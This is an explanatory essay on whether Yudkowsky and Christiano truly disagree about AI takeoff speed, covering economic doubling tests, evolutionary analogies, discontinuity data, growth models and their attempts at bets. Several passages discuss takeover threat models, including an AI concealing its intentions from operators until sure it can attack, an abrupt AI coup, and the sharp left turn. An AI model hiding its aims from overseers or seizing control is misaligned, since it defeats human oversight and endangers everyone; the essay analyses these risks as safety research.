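# Do Yudkowsky and Christiano really disagree about AI takeoff?

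## What Christiano and Yudkowsky each said would happen

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having modest effects on the world to far exceeding human abilities. Some people who study the risks of advanced AI expect several years of visible, accelerating change, so that the world is already strange by the time superintelligent machines exist. Others expect life to go on much as usual until it ends very suddenly. Paul Christiano is the best-known defender of the gradual view, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the sudden one.

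Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Christiano ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and had moved to the Alignment Research Center when Filan (2021) interviewed him about how AI could go badly wrong. Both men think AI is dangerous. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) recounts an earlier debate about takeoff, in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson defended gradual change against Yudkowsky, who expected the whole takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years.

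In September 2021 Yudkowsky argued with Christiano and several others, including the AI researcher Richard Ngo, on a Discord server. MIRI began publishing the logs that November and left them "deliberately highly unedited and raw". On 14 September Yudkowsky posted objections to Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", one section at a time. Christiano then joined the discussion, and the two spent a good part of that log asking each other what their words meant.

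### The doubling test

Christiano had tried to define "slow takeoff" in advance in his 2018 essay. He predicted that world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces, would double over some complete four-year interval before the first single year in which it doubled. (He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.) Takeoff is slow in his sense if the four-year doubling comes first, and fast if the decisive change comes before AI has sped up the whole economy in this way.

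Output that doubles in *T* years at a steady pace grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 each year. That is 9% for an eight-year doubling, 19% for four years, 41% for two and 100% for one. At the usual 3% growth, doubling takes about 23 years. So "slow" takeoff means the world economy grows roughly six times faster than usual for four years, and then faster still.

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which should already change the world almost as much. In the live debate, he said AI would get steadily more useful in each field until its output was comparable to that of the people working there. From then, he said, AI's impact would take something like a year to double, whereas in a sudden takeoff it would take weeks.

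Christiano expected investors to notice AI's potential. He put spending in 2021 at around $10 billion a year on AI research and around $100 billion on hardware research, and he imagined trillions by the time it mattered. With so many people funded to look for every improvement, he thought a small team was unlikely to get far ahead using a cheap idea that everyone else had missed. He told Yudkowsky that his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if total research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

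Christiano was moderately confident in these predictions. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, so a fast takeoff would surprise him but not refute his view. Christiano has put the more extreme world that Yudkowsky describes at 10 to 20%.

### Business as usual, then a sudden end

In the essay, Christiano described the fast view as one in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky did not accept this as a description of his view. His main forecast had no economic boom at all: "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

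Much of Yudkowsky's explanation is that government restrictions limit how much new technology can raise output. People can already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, and the rest of the time is spent getting approval, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. Flawless machine translation would not open borders, because language is not what keeps most of them closed. If governments wanted to double output, they could allow more housing and immigration now, but they don't. A company about to build a world-ending AI might well be able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but the AI, which needs no approval, would end the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car. Yudkowsky also thinks world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, but that an AI building its own molecular machinery could move it off that trend permanently.

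Christiano answered that he did expect people to build factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, and the contents of data centres. He thought some countries might refuse, but that the whole world was unlikely to. He also didn't think adoption had to reach very many people. He estimated that Google was 1% of the US economy and imagined it and its peers growing to 10 or 20%.

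Yudkowsky seems to be right about industries like drugs and housing, where approval and zoning are slow for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Christiano seems to be right about firms that use AI to write their own software or design their own chips, which face few such barriers. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would look to lightly regulated products such as coding assistants. Neither man worked out whether those parts of the economy could raise growth in total output to 19%.

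Yudkowsky had another reason to expect few warnings. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to be caught, while an AI that was certain of hiding everything would attack. Two hours of development might be enough to turn the first AI into the second. Christiano (2022) replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which selects strongly against a system that holds back. He argued that by the time any AI can design molecular machines, earlier ones will have openly done something only slightly less impressive. This is a good reply for ordinary skills, but it has less force against an AI that performs well at everything its developers measure and conceals only what it would do with an opportunity to take over.

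Both reasons rest on Yudkowsky's belief that general intelligence can arrive in one large step. He based this belief on the comparison between chimps and humans and on the idea of self-improving AI. He thought the failure of Christiano's forecast was "massively overdetermined". But he cared little about the test, because he thought Christiano could technically win it and everyone would still die. For example, he could imagine a group using a persuasive language model to talk voters into open borders and new housing, which would double world output over four years before real general AI arrived.

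### Three invented histories

If annual growth runs 3%, 6%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 35%, 60%, 100%, output grows by a factor of 2.05 over the four years from 10% to 35%. This takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense because a complete four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling, even though the economy goes from ordinary growth to doubling annually in seven years. If growth instead runs 3%, 6%, 12%, 30%, 100%, it still rises every year, but output grows by a factor of only 1.59 in the four years before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast. The classification therefore depends on how steeply growth climbs, and a takeoff can count as fast even if the growth curve has no break in it.

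Next, suppose that growth stays at 5% a year until an AI kills everyone one afternoon. Over any four years before then, output rises by about 22%, far less than a doubling. This is Yudkowsky's forecast, and it is the kind of thing people mean by a fast takeoff. The test is hard to apply literally here, because output may never double in a year if everyone is dead. Yudkowsky was happy to count an AI's conversion of the solar system as the first one-year doubling, which makes this scenario a fast takeoff under the test.

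Finally, an AI company's systems could improve steadily without the public seeing it. One year they double the pace of the company's research, six months later they double it again, and each version is a little better than the last. The company sells hardly any of this because regulators and customers move slowly, so world output keeps growing at its usual 3% a year until the catastrophe. An engineer at the company would have seen no jump, but an economist looking at output would have seen the same history as in Yudkowsky's forecast. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide presentation, distinguishes the speed at which AI's *capabilities* grow around the human level from the speed at which its *impact* on the world grows, and the two differ in this case.

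Both men could say that this closed-laboratory history fits what they predicted, and to that extent they would be describing the same events in different words. Christiano's main view, he told Yudkowsky, was that whatever the world-ending system does, earlier systems could do practically the same thing. That holds inside the laboratory, even though the takeoff fails Christiano's own test. Yudkowsky had guaranteed that after any fast takeoff, someone could look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one.

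When Christiano raised the prospect of AI doing all AI research, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, and so doesn't happen. Christiano expected it to happen gradually and before then. In the closed-laboratory history he is right about that, and no statistic of world output would show it. But he also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to, and then one day become willing, which brings him close to Yudkowsky.

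### Complaints about the vocabulary

Kokotajlo had also noticed the gap between economic output and danger. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and any economic boom, but the two may depend on different abilities and follow them after different delays. AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, across many jobs, to speed up the whole economy, but one very clever system might be enough to be the power behind a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day. If rival states hoarded their best AI in a cold war, that would also keep it out of the growth figures.

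Kokotajlo offered the historical parallel that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was still on its ancient trend and did not really pick up until around 1850. He warned against relying on the analogy, which is loose because the conquests took centuries and no single technology drove them. He proposed defining a slow takeoff by the conditions that would make it safer: small failures that people can learn from, AI systems of different kinds, widespread alarm, progress spread over many projects, and a world that has visibly become strange.

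He then showed that a takeoff can be slow by his standard and fast by Christiano's. If new AI products take years to spread, profitable early systems can alarm everyone before economic growth jumps from 3% to 300%. The reverse can happen if a government pools a country's computing power to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI outmanoeuvres its opponents early but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years, long after anyone could have changed the outcome.

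Christiano was not persuaded. According to Kokotajlo, he still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because AI products would have far shorter development cycles than earlier inventions and companies could deploy each one in the months or years before a much better one existed. He and Yudkowsky therefore really disagree about how long the delay would be, but Kokotajlo's objection to the measure holds whichever of them is right.

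Christiano and Yudkowsky have also argued over the word "slow". Christiano wrote in 2018 that a slower takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. The claim is true if one counts backwards from the arrival of superintelligence in each forecast, but the two sides do not agree on when that will be. People who expected a slow takeoff usually expected the large effects to come later, counting forwards from 2021.

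Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, made almost the opposite objection in *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* (2024). He had long taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time. He came to think that a gradual takeoff might well be faster, because people would start using AI to build better AI earlier, and he feared that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude that they had plenty of time. He proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

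Commenters under his post doubted that any pair of adjectives would work. One pointed out that progress could be perfectly smooth and still go from the first transformative AI to superintelligence in a year, if superintelligence took only about three times as much computation to train. Another observed that "slow" means more than ten years to some people and more than six months to others, and preferred to name a starting point and an end point and say how long he expected the interval to be.

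### Why the speed matters for safety

If weaker systems come first and stay around for a while, people can study how they fail, and perhaps use them to help with alignment. Yudkowsky's dialogues with Ngo were largely about whether such help is possible. They centred on what Yudkowsky calls pivotal acts, actions that would prevent every later AI from destroying the world. In MIRI's summary, he argued that any pivotal act that could work requires a powerful process that searches through possible futures and selects plans that score well, and that such a process is very dangerous by default. In Rohin Shah's summary for the Alignment Newsletter (2022), AI improves until it is generally intelligent, and then either the world ends or someone uses the AI for a pivotal act before a more careless developer ends the world. This sequence leaves little room for a long period in which AI is useful and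 harmless.

In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo observed that AI had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems much less general than people had expected to need. He predicted that narrow AI would surpass humans in many types of scientific research. If he was right, researchers could get superhuman help from systems still too narrow to take over. Tallinn, an investor who followed the debate and wrote comments on it, thought the main crux was the related question of what the space of possible minds is like and what that implies about takeoff.

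Yudkowsky also expected a period of warning to do little good, even if one came. Christiano had written that everyone would probably be freaking out already by the time incredibly powerful AI emerged. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, when rich countries bought their own vaccines, built few extra factories and let regulators keep to their usual pace. He expected governments to behave similarly with AI, so he would see much less value than Christiano in two more years of visible danger.

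In 2022, Christiano published a list of where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky. The agreements may surprise readers who take his term "slow" takeoff literally. He thought there was a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist. He expected the world to become unrecognisable within years, rather than decades, of AI having a large impact, with a real chance that it would take only months, and he saw no strong technical barrier near the human level. He also agreed that trial and error, the usual way of fixing technology, may not solve alignment, because companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving it.

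The first disagreement is about how much people can learn before they must get alignment right. Christiano accepted that developers have to succeed on the first attempt at which failure would be fatal, but he thought earlier attempts could teach them something, since researchers can build small models of alignment failures and test their methods on them. He also expected AI to become useful in research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, at first in small ways, by generating ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting fixes. He thought AI that could double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research. He expected self-improvement to look like ordinary research and development that gradually gets better, so he rejected the idea of a threshold at which AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself".

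Christiano says he stated most of these disagreements without argument, so the list is better evidence of what he believed than of whether he was right. His point about research help also depends on what companies choose to do. If AI doubles the speed of both alignment and capabilities research, dangerous systems arrive sooner too, and alignment advances relative to capabilities only if someone assigns enough of the new labour to it. In a comment that Alexander quotes, Arnold found Christiano's world potentially more frightening than Yudkowsky's, because nobody in it can plan on conditions staying the same and fairly stupid AI systems might kill everyone before clever ones could.

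## Evolution, past inventions and growth models as evidence

### Chimps and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that general intelligence can arrive in one large step is human evolution, where it seems to have done so once. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of human brain technology but far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet. Natural selection adds genes slowly, so the two species can't differ by very many changes. Human brains evolved to chip handaxes and outwit other humans, yet they also built nuclear plants. He concludes that a small change to a chimp-like brain can open up a huge range of abilities at once.

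Christiano answered in his 2018 essay that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology. Selection gradually improves the traits it selects for, but other traits can change very fast, because easy gains in them may lie unused for a long time. A chimp gets little benefit from being slightly better at science. AI developers want useful machines, so they will take any easy improvement in usefulness as soon as they find it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, which wouldn't happen to a company that had cared about sales all along.

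In their September debate, Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano that generality should rise along a different curve when people are aiming for it. But he thought the human case still shows what designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that developers might come across such a design too. He also pointed out that Christiano's forecast requires an AI general enough to double the world economy in four years but not general enough to build a much better AI in that time. Smooth progress is therefore a specific forecast too, and Christiano can't establish it just by showing that evolution differs from AI development.

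Six days later, in a discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asked how much of Yudkowsky's view depended on hominids having evolved a better brain algorithm rather than a bigger brain. He said intelligence would be less scary if hominids had only added more of the same and got predictably more of the same returns. He didn't believe that had happened, because elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours, and large dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily than hominids could. Christiano thought the difference between chimps and humans was mostly size, or changes that go along with size. He argued that brains had been growing unusually fast in both primates and birds, so whatever was special had started long before humans.

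Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked on the brain evidence independently, gave Yudkowsky figures on neurons and brain mass in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, probably to control the trunk, and the human cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's. Brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates, so having ten times the neurons requires a brain 40 times heavier in a rodent but only about 13 times heavier in a primate. This primate advantage is a hardware innovation. Shulman admitted that brain volume explains only a minority of the genetic influence on human intelligence and that the evidence did not cleanly settle the matter.

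Yudkowsky then turned out to be surest of an algorithmic innovation somewhere between dinosaurs and primates, and much less committed to a major one between chimps and humans. Cotra asked why, in that case, he thought the corresponding innovation in AI was still to come. Perhaps it was the invention of neural networks, or of the method for training them, and everything since has been scaling up. I think this is the best objection to the chimp argument, which is striking because humans and chimps diverged so recently. But scaling up can also be quick. Alexander notes that seven million years out of the 500 million since the Cambrian corresponds to about one year of the history of AI, though he calls the comparison very forced.

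### Cheetahs and robot designers

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed evolution again. Yudkowsky imagined that brains produce a substance called G, and that a species needs a lot of it before it can beat specialists. Even a thousand years ago, cheetahs ran faster than any human could travel. An investor who cared only about speed would have put money into muscles and tendons, and would have seen no reason to copy humans until very late. Similarly, companies might invest heavily in profitable specialised robots and ignore the research that leads to general AI.

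In Christiano's analogy, natural selection making faster cheetahs is like engineers making more profitable robots, and natural selection making smarter hominids is like other engineers making more general AI. Humans eventually built cars, just as general AI will eventually make better robots. Yudkowsky said that if AI followed the same pattern, it would become able to build more profitable robots an hour before it could take over the world. He added that this was not his median estimate.

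But Christiano cared about a different event, when AI replaces the *people who design* the robots. He asked whether that happens an hour before an AI takes over the world or more like two years before. We can't answer this from evolution, because natural selection had no designers to help, so an early human who was good at breeding animals could not speed up the evolution of the human brain. A mediocre AI can help people build its successor, and Christiano expected it to be "spectacularly valuable" for that years before the end of the world. Yudkowsky, as in September, put the replacement of human designers at or after the end of the world.

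This is a real disagreement about the order of events, and people can check it while they are still alive. It also makes much of the argument about investment less important. Yudkowsky is right that factory robots may attract money that does little for general AI. But if AI is already speeding up AI research, its developers have a reason to invest in it even if it works badly as a factory robot.

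### The nuclear reactor

Christiano wrote that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work like that, and gave the example of a nuclear reactor, where a small change in the design can turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows exponentially. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. With a factor of 0.999, the number of neutrons falls to 37% of its starting value after 1,000 generations. With a factor of 1.001, which is 0.2% higher, it grows to 2.7 times its starting value after 1,000 generations and about 22,000 times after 10,000.

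The analogy doesn't establish how fast AI would improve. Once the factor passes 1, growth continues, but its speed depends on how long a generation lasts and how far the factor is above 1. At a factor of 1.001, neutrons take 693 generations to double. If each generation of AI research took a week, doubling at that factor would take 13 years, and if it took an hour, 29 days. Neutron generations are extremely short, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI research can be anything like that.

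Alexander doubts that the analogy to nuclear criticality fits, because nothing in AI corresponds to losing neutrons. An AI that makes an improvement keeps it, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is in some sense above the threshold. He imagines that Elon Musk can edit his own brain and makes one breakthrough in the first year, which raises his IQ by a point. Musk's second breakthrough might come sooner because he is smarter, or later because he has already made the easiest one. Alexander finds this a more useful way to think about self-improvement than criticality.

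Christiano would instead ask how long each AI system would need to reach superintelligence with no human help. He guessed that this time halves every year. Cotra thought the main disagreement was about how long it is when it first becomes finite. For Yudkowsky it drops from infinity to something short, and for Christiano it drops to something very long and then shrinks. On Christiano's view, AI takes over the research only when it becomes about as fast as the humans, so doublings that had taken a year start to take six months, then three. If that pattern continued, all the remaining doublings would fit within one year. This is still very fast, and Shulman likewise expected an intelligence explosion less than a year after broadly human-level AI. But Christiano rejects a jump from almost no self-improvement to superintelligence within hours.

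### How often inventions jump

Christiano thought that almost every technology of the last few centuries had developed gradually, with nuclear weapons as the most extreme exception. The research group AI Impacts collected data on this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it updated until 2020. It gathered about ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, many in response to questions it posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). It ended up with data on 38 trends, such as the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the strength of chess programs.

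They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years ahead of schedule. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point stood out.

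Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found ten events that produced large, robust jumps in progress. They include an Egyptian pyramid, two telegraph cables, the first intercontinental missile and a German gun that shelled Paris from 75 miles away. Of the 38 trends she examined, 12 contained at least one such jump, and on average about 14% of a trend's total progress came from these jumps. She says they are more common than she had thought. Neither of the two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

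People had suggested these cases as likely jumps, so the 32% is not an estimate for technology in general. AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound for similar trends. *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a follow-up that looked at 50 technologies, puts the rate of jumps at about 4 in 50 and suggests that even this may be too high. Still, neither figure fits a view in which jumps essentially never happen.

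The details support Christiano's view more than the total does. Jumps were far more common in features of a product, like the size of a ship, than in other measures (4.6 per trend against 0.7, counting all jumps of more than ten years' progress). Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, but at first they may not have been any cheaper per unit of explosive power. This is roughly what one would expect if measures that many people are trying to improve usually improve smoothly.

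The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, fits Yudkowsky's view better. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't cross the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The first crossing was then about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Grace points out that a Wright Flyer with enough range in 1903 would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aircraft improved gradually, but the speed record for crossing the Atlantic still jumped. Someone could have seen the jump coming by watching planes, but not by watching only ships.

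Yudkowsky didn't think bridges or bombs had anything to do with AI. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed the study with others, Rob Bensinger of MIRI made the same objection more carefully. He said that either an undiscovered algorithm can do human-level science cheaply or none can, and ships would have grown at the same rate in both cases. Cotra answered that the study is about how often someone finds a trick that greatly improves a technology when many others are already working hard on it. Shulman added that such a trick arriving just as AI begins to speed up its own development would be a "separate, additional miracle". I think the study is good evidence about tricks of this kind, but much weaker evidence about whether ordinary progress will cross a threshold with enormous consequences, as planes did in 1919.

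The board game Go is a harder case for Christiano. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, and Christiano's best guess was that the improved version was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He and Shulman attributed the jump to investment, because individuals or small groups had written Go programs until DeepMind spent far more. Shulman had used this reasoning to bet on AlphaGo before the match. He said that hardware progress is quite continuous and that software rarely makes ten years of progress in one, especially where the market is large. On this account, a similar leap in general AI would require a rich laboratory to suddenly take up a neglected approach, and Christiano expects heavy investment to make that unlikely.

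### What the growth models add

Economists' models of research provide something closer to the multiplication factor Yudkowsky wanted. Let *r* be the number of times technology doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. For computer chips, *r* is high. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Shulman discussed data in which transistor density grew by about 35% a year while the number of researchers grew by 7%, and he estimated that compute doubled four to five times for each doubling of labour.

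Suppose that AI does all the research on its own software, and that the amount of research it does is proportional to how good the software is. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more if *r* is below 1. With *r* = 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the tenth takes about two months, and the software becomes a thousand times better in about three years. With *r* = 0.7, the tenth doubling takes seven years. So *r* = 1 is a critical value, like the one in a reactor, except that progress below it slows down instead of dying out. Just above it, progress speeds up gradually, over years.

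Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) puts this feedback into a model of the whole economy. In the model, spending on AI, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms help determine "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of human cognitive work, including research, and this makes effective compute grow faster. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of that work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. He gave about a one in four chance that it would take less than a year.

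The most important assumption is how much more effective compute full automation needs than 20% automation. Davidson's best guess was about 10,000 times as much. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, closing this gap would take four years without feedback, and less with it. Yudkowsky in effect believes the gap could be tiny, because the missing piece is a core of general intelligence that starts to work once someone puts it together. Davidson's model can show what would follow from a tiny gap, but because the gap's size is an assumption, the model can't test whether Yudkowsky is right.

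In 2025 Davidson and others at Forethought, a research organisation, asked what would happen if only software improved and the number of chips stayed fixed. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson argued from past gains in algorithms that *r* could well be above 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden then combined estimates of the initial boost when AI takes over the research, *r*, and how far software can improve before reaching physical limits. They let *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years would.

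The range for *r* includes both values where progress slows down and values where it explodes, so the model mostly turns uncertainty about research returns into uncertainty about speed. Another serious objection is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a million automated researchers sharing the same chips may spend most of their time waiting. If experiments are the bottleneck, extra labour speeds up progress much less than the simple calculation implies.

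The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, tried to deal with this in a model it released in December 2025. Its inputs are computing power, human and AI coding labour, and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments that teach a lot. Its main outputs are a date for fully automated coding and the time from then to superintelligence. In the model, the speed of takeoff depends on whether the AI's taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If it does, progress can keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips; otherwise, the pace depends much more on how quickly companies can add chips.

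All of these models are smooth, but some of their runs are still frighteningly fast. They support Christiano in that AI speeds up research before taking it over. They also make smoothness less reassuring, because the whole acceleration could happen inside a laboratory in a few months. To get Yudkowsky's takeoff of a few hours, one would have to choose very extreme inputs or separately assume that generality arrives suddenly.

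### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, gave the argument from evolution a new form in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects an AI's abilities at some point to start working far outside the situations it was trained on, as human abilities did, while the good behaviour its developers trained into it does not carry over. He calls this the sharp left turn. He argues that false beliefs get corrected because plans based on them fail, but nothing similar corrects bad goals. For example, evolution selected humans for having children, but humans invented contraception once they were clever enough.

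In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope replied that he thinks human abilities took off because of culture. Evolution changes the genome only a little in each generation, while a brain learns an enormous amount in one lifetime, and for most of history nearly all of that learning was lost at death. Language and teaching let people pass it on, so a huge amount of learning that would have been lost suddenly began to accumulate. AI training doesn't have a similar loss to fix, because it directly adjusts the network that does the work, keeps the result, and already uses much of what people have written down. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, for instance if AI automates AI research, but he doesn't think AI development would have to repeat what happened to humans.

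On the speed of progress, this mostly repeats the old dispute. Christiano had said that evolution neglected an easy gain that developers would not neglect. Pope's reply is stronger because it specifies the gain, but it also suggests that a jump could come from any kind of learning that AI systems still discard. Yudkowsky had sketched such a case in November 2021, when Holden Karnofsky, another participant in the MIRI conversations, asked him how small an improvement could set off a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky imagined a new technique that looks like a 20% improvement but lets an AI keep learning as it acts in the world, which had not worked before. Christiano would expect a weak version of that technique to come first.

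The part about alignment does change the dispute, because it doesn't depend on a jump in abilities. Abilities could rise smoothly for years, and systems could behave well at every level developers had tested but badly at the next. Christiano hopes that smaller failures along the way would teach people how to prevent this. Even if Pope's argument about culture is entirely right, it doesn't establish whether they would.

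## The attempts to turn the disagreement into bets

Christiano and Yudkowsky ended their September 2021 debate by agreeing to look for testable predictions about the next five years, hoping that one of them would prove clearly better at forecasting. This was harder than they expected, because both forecasts begin with years of steady growth. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander wrote that "these worlds look the same until you are dead".

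An outcome is evidence for one forecaster over another only if they gave it different probabilities. If Yudkowsky and Christiano both give a 90% chance that AI companies will spend more next year than this year, an increase won't show which of them to trust. If one had said 90% and the other 45%, a reader who had trusted them equally should favour the first by two to one after an increase. Ten years of smooth progress would therefore be weak evidence for Christiano, unless Yudkowsky had expected progress in those years to be less smooth.

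### Why they kept agreeing

Christiano thought Yudkowsky *should* have expected that. He offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. He asked why an idea from nowhere would have less than a 10% chance of beating Google at translation if it had a 50% chance of beating all the big laboratories to transformative AI. Christiano based his own view of general AI on beliefs that he also used to predict ordinary events, and he thought it was an important difference between them if Yudkowsky's view had no consequences for such events.

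Yudkowsky replied that both of them would predict the near future by extending straight lines for as long as there were lines to extend. He also said they cared about different measures. Christiano had opinions about how much money goes into Intel, a subject Yudkowsky had never tried to master. Yudkowsky could imagine translation or romantic chatbots suddenly getting much better, but he didn't know whether anyone's profits would jump as a result. Whenever he tried to name an event that would count against Christiano's view, he felt Christiano told him the present world was too unlike the future one.

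Christiano suggested collecting many small disagreements. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five surprising events a 20% chance and Christiano gives each 5%. If none happens, the evidence favours Christiano by (0.95/0.80)^5, or about 2.4 to 1. If exactly one happens, it favours Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. Yudkowsky expected roughly this pattern. He said that even in a world of jerky progress, Christiano would gain a little credit most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two. They never had the long list of bets they would need to tell that world from one of smooth progress.

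They also disagreed about method. Christiano predicts how well a technology will work from how well it works now and how fast it is improving. Yudkowsky wants to know what produces the trend. Alexander recounts Yudkowsky's old argument against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected the density of transistors to go on doubling every 18 months even after superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky imagined minds running a million times faster than ours. If thinking were the only bottleneck, they would do 18 months of chip research in 47 seconds.

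This is a good reason to distrust a trend once its causes have changed, but a weak one in the years when human engineers still do most of the work. Alexander compared those years to walking a thousand miles across a gently sloping plateau. The walker may have met a few small cliffs already, and there may be a huge one just out of sight, but he would still want positive evidence before expecting it.

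### One trend, two descriptions

Alexander's readers then argued over whether language models had already jumped. Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's GPT models had appeared surprisingly suddenly. Matthew Barnett pointed out that they had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. (A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.)

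Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave two answers. One was that trends don't continue by themselves. Each method improves quickly for a while and then levels off, so someone has to find the next one. Gwern thought GPT-3 was important because it showed that simply making models bigger still worked. Alexander granted this but didn't see how it weakened Christiano's position.

Gwern also answered that people can't tell from a model's prediction error what it can do. No one could work out from the scores alone that a model with an error of 0.80 will be useful, while one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. Alexander imagined perplexity falling by one point a year, with the AI useless at 80 and able to take over the world at 79. A researcher could have predicted the year it would reach 79 without having any idea what would happen then.

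Yudkowsky called the gradualist position a shell game. He argued that gradualists find a smooth trend underlying abilities that develop in jumps, then expect everyone to believe the abilities will be smooth too. He thought the trend would be useful if we had watched AI develop on several other planets and knew where along it the jumps occur. Christiano called this argument "totally bogus". He was happy to predict gradual change in the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or its scores on any existing benchmark, and Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he didn't like those.

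Christiano's offer is fair for anything that people have been measuring for a few years. It is less useful for an ability no AI has shown before, because there is no past trend to extrapolate. Olympiad mathematics was such an ability in 2021, which is probably why the two men were able to find a disagreement there.

Readers of the debate moved a little towards Yudkowsky. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Christiano's doubling test would come out his way fell by about 4 points to 69%, still close to Christiano's own estimate of two in three. Rafael Harth asked readers to place themselves on a scale from 1, strongly Christiano, to 9, strongly Yudkowsky, and the median moved from 5 to 7. Alexander summarized this as "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". That is right for Metaculus, but a median of 7 is on Yudkowsky's side of Harth's scale. The polls measure how persuasive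 the two men were, and neither had offered much new evidence.

### The Atari result

In November 2021 Yudkowsky said that one result, if true, would falsify Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, a program that reached 194% of the average human score on a set of Atari games after two hours of play. It built on DeepMind's MuZero, which had trained on 200 million frames, while EfficientZero apparently needed only 100,000. If the two had been equally good, that would have been a 2,000-fold improvement.

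But MuZero reached a higher score with its 200 million frames. Gwern compared EfficientZero with a version of MuZero designed to learn from less play, giving both the same small amount. EfficientZero scored about 190% of the human level, and the MuZero version scored about 50%. If scores rise in proportion to play at that stage, the MuZero version would need 3.8 times as much play (190/50) to catch up. Christiano thought the field had already improved about fourfold in one recent year and twofold in the next, so another factor of four didn't surprise him.

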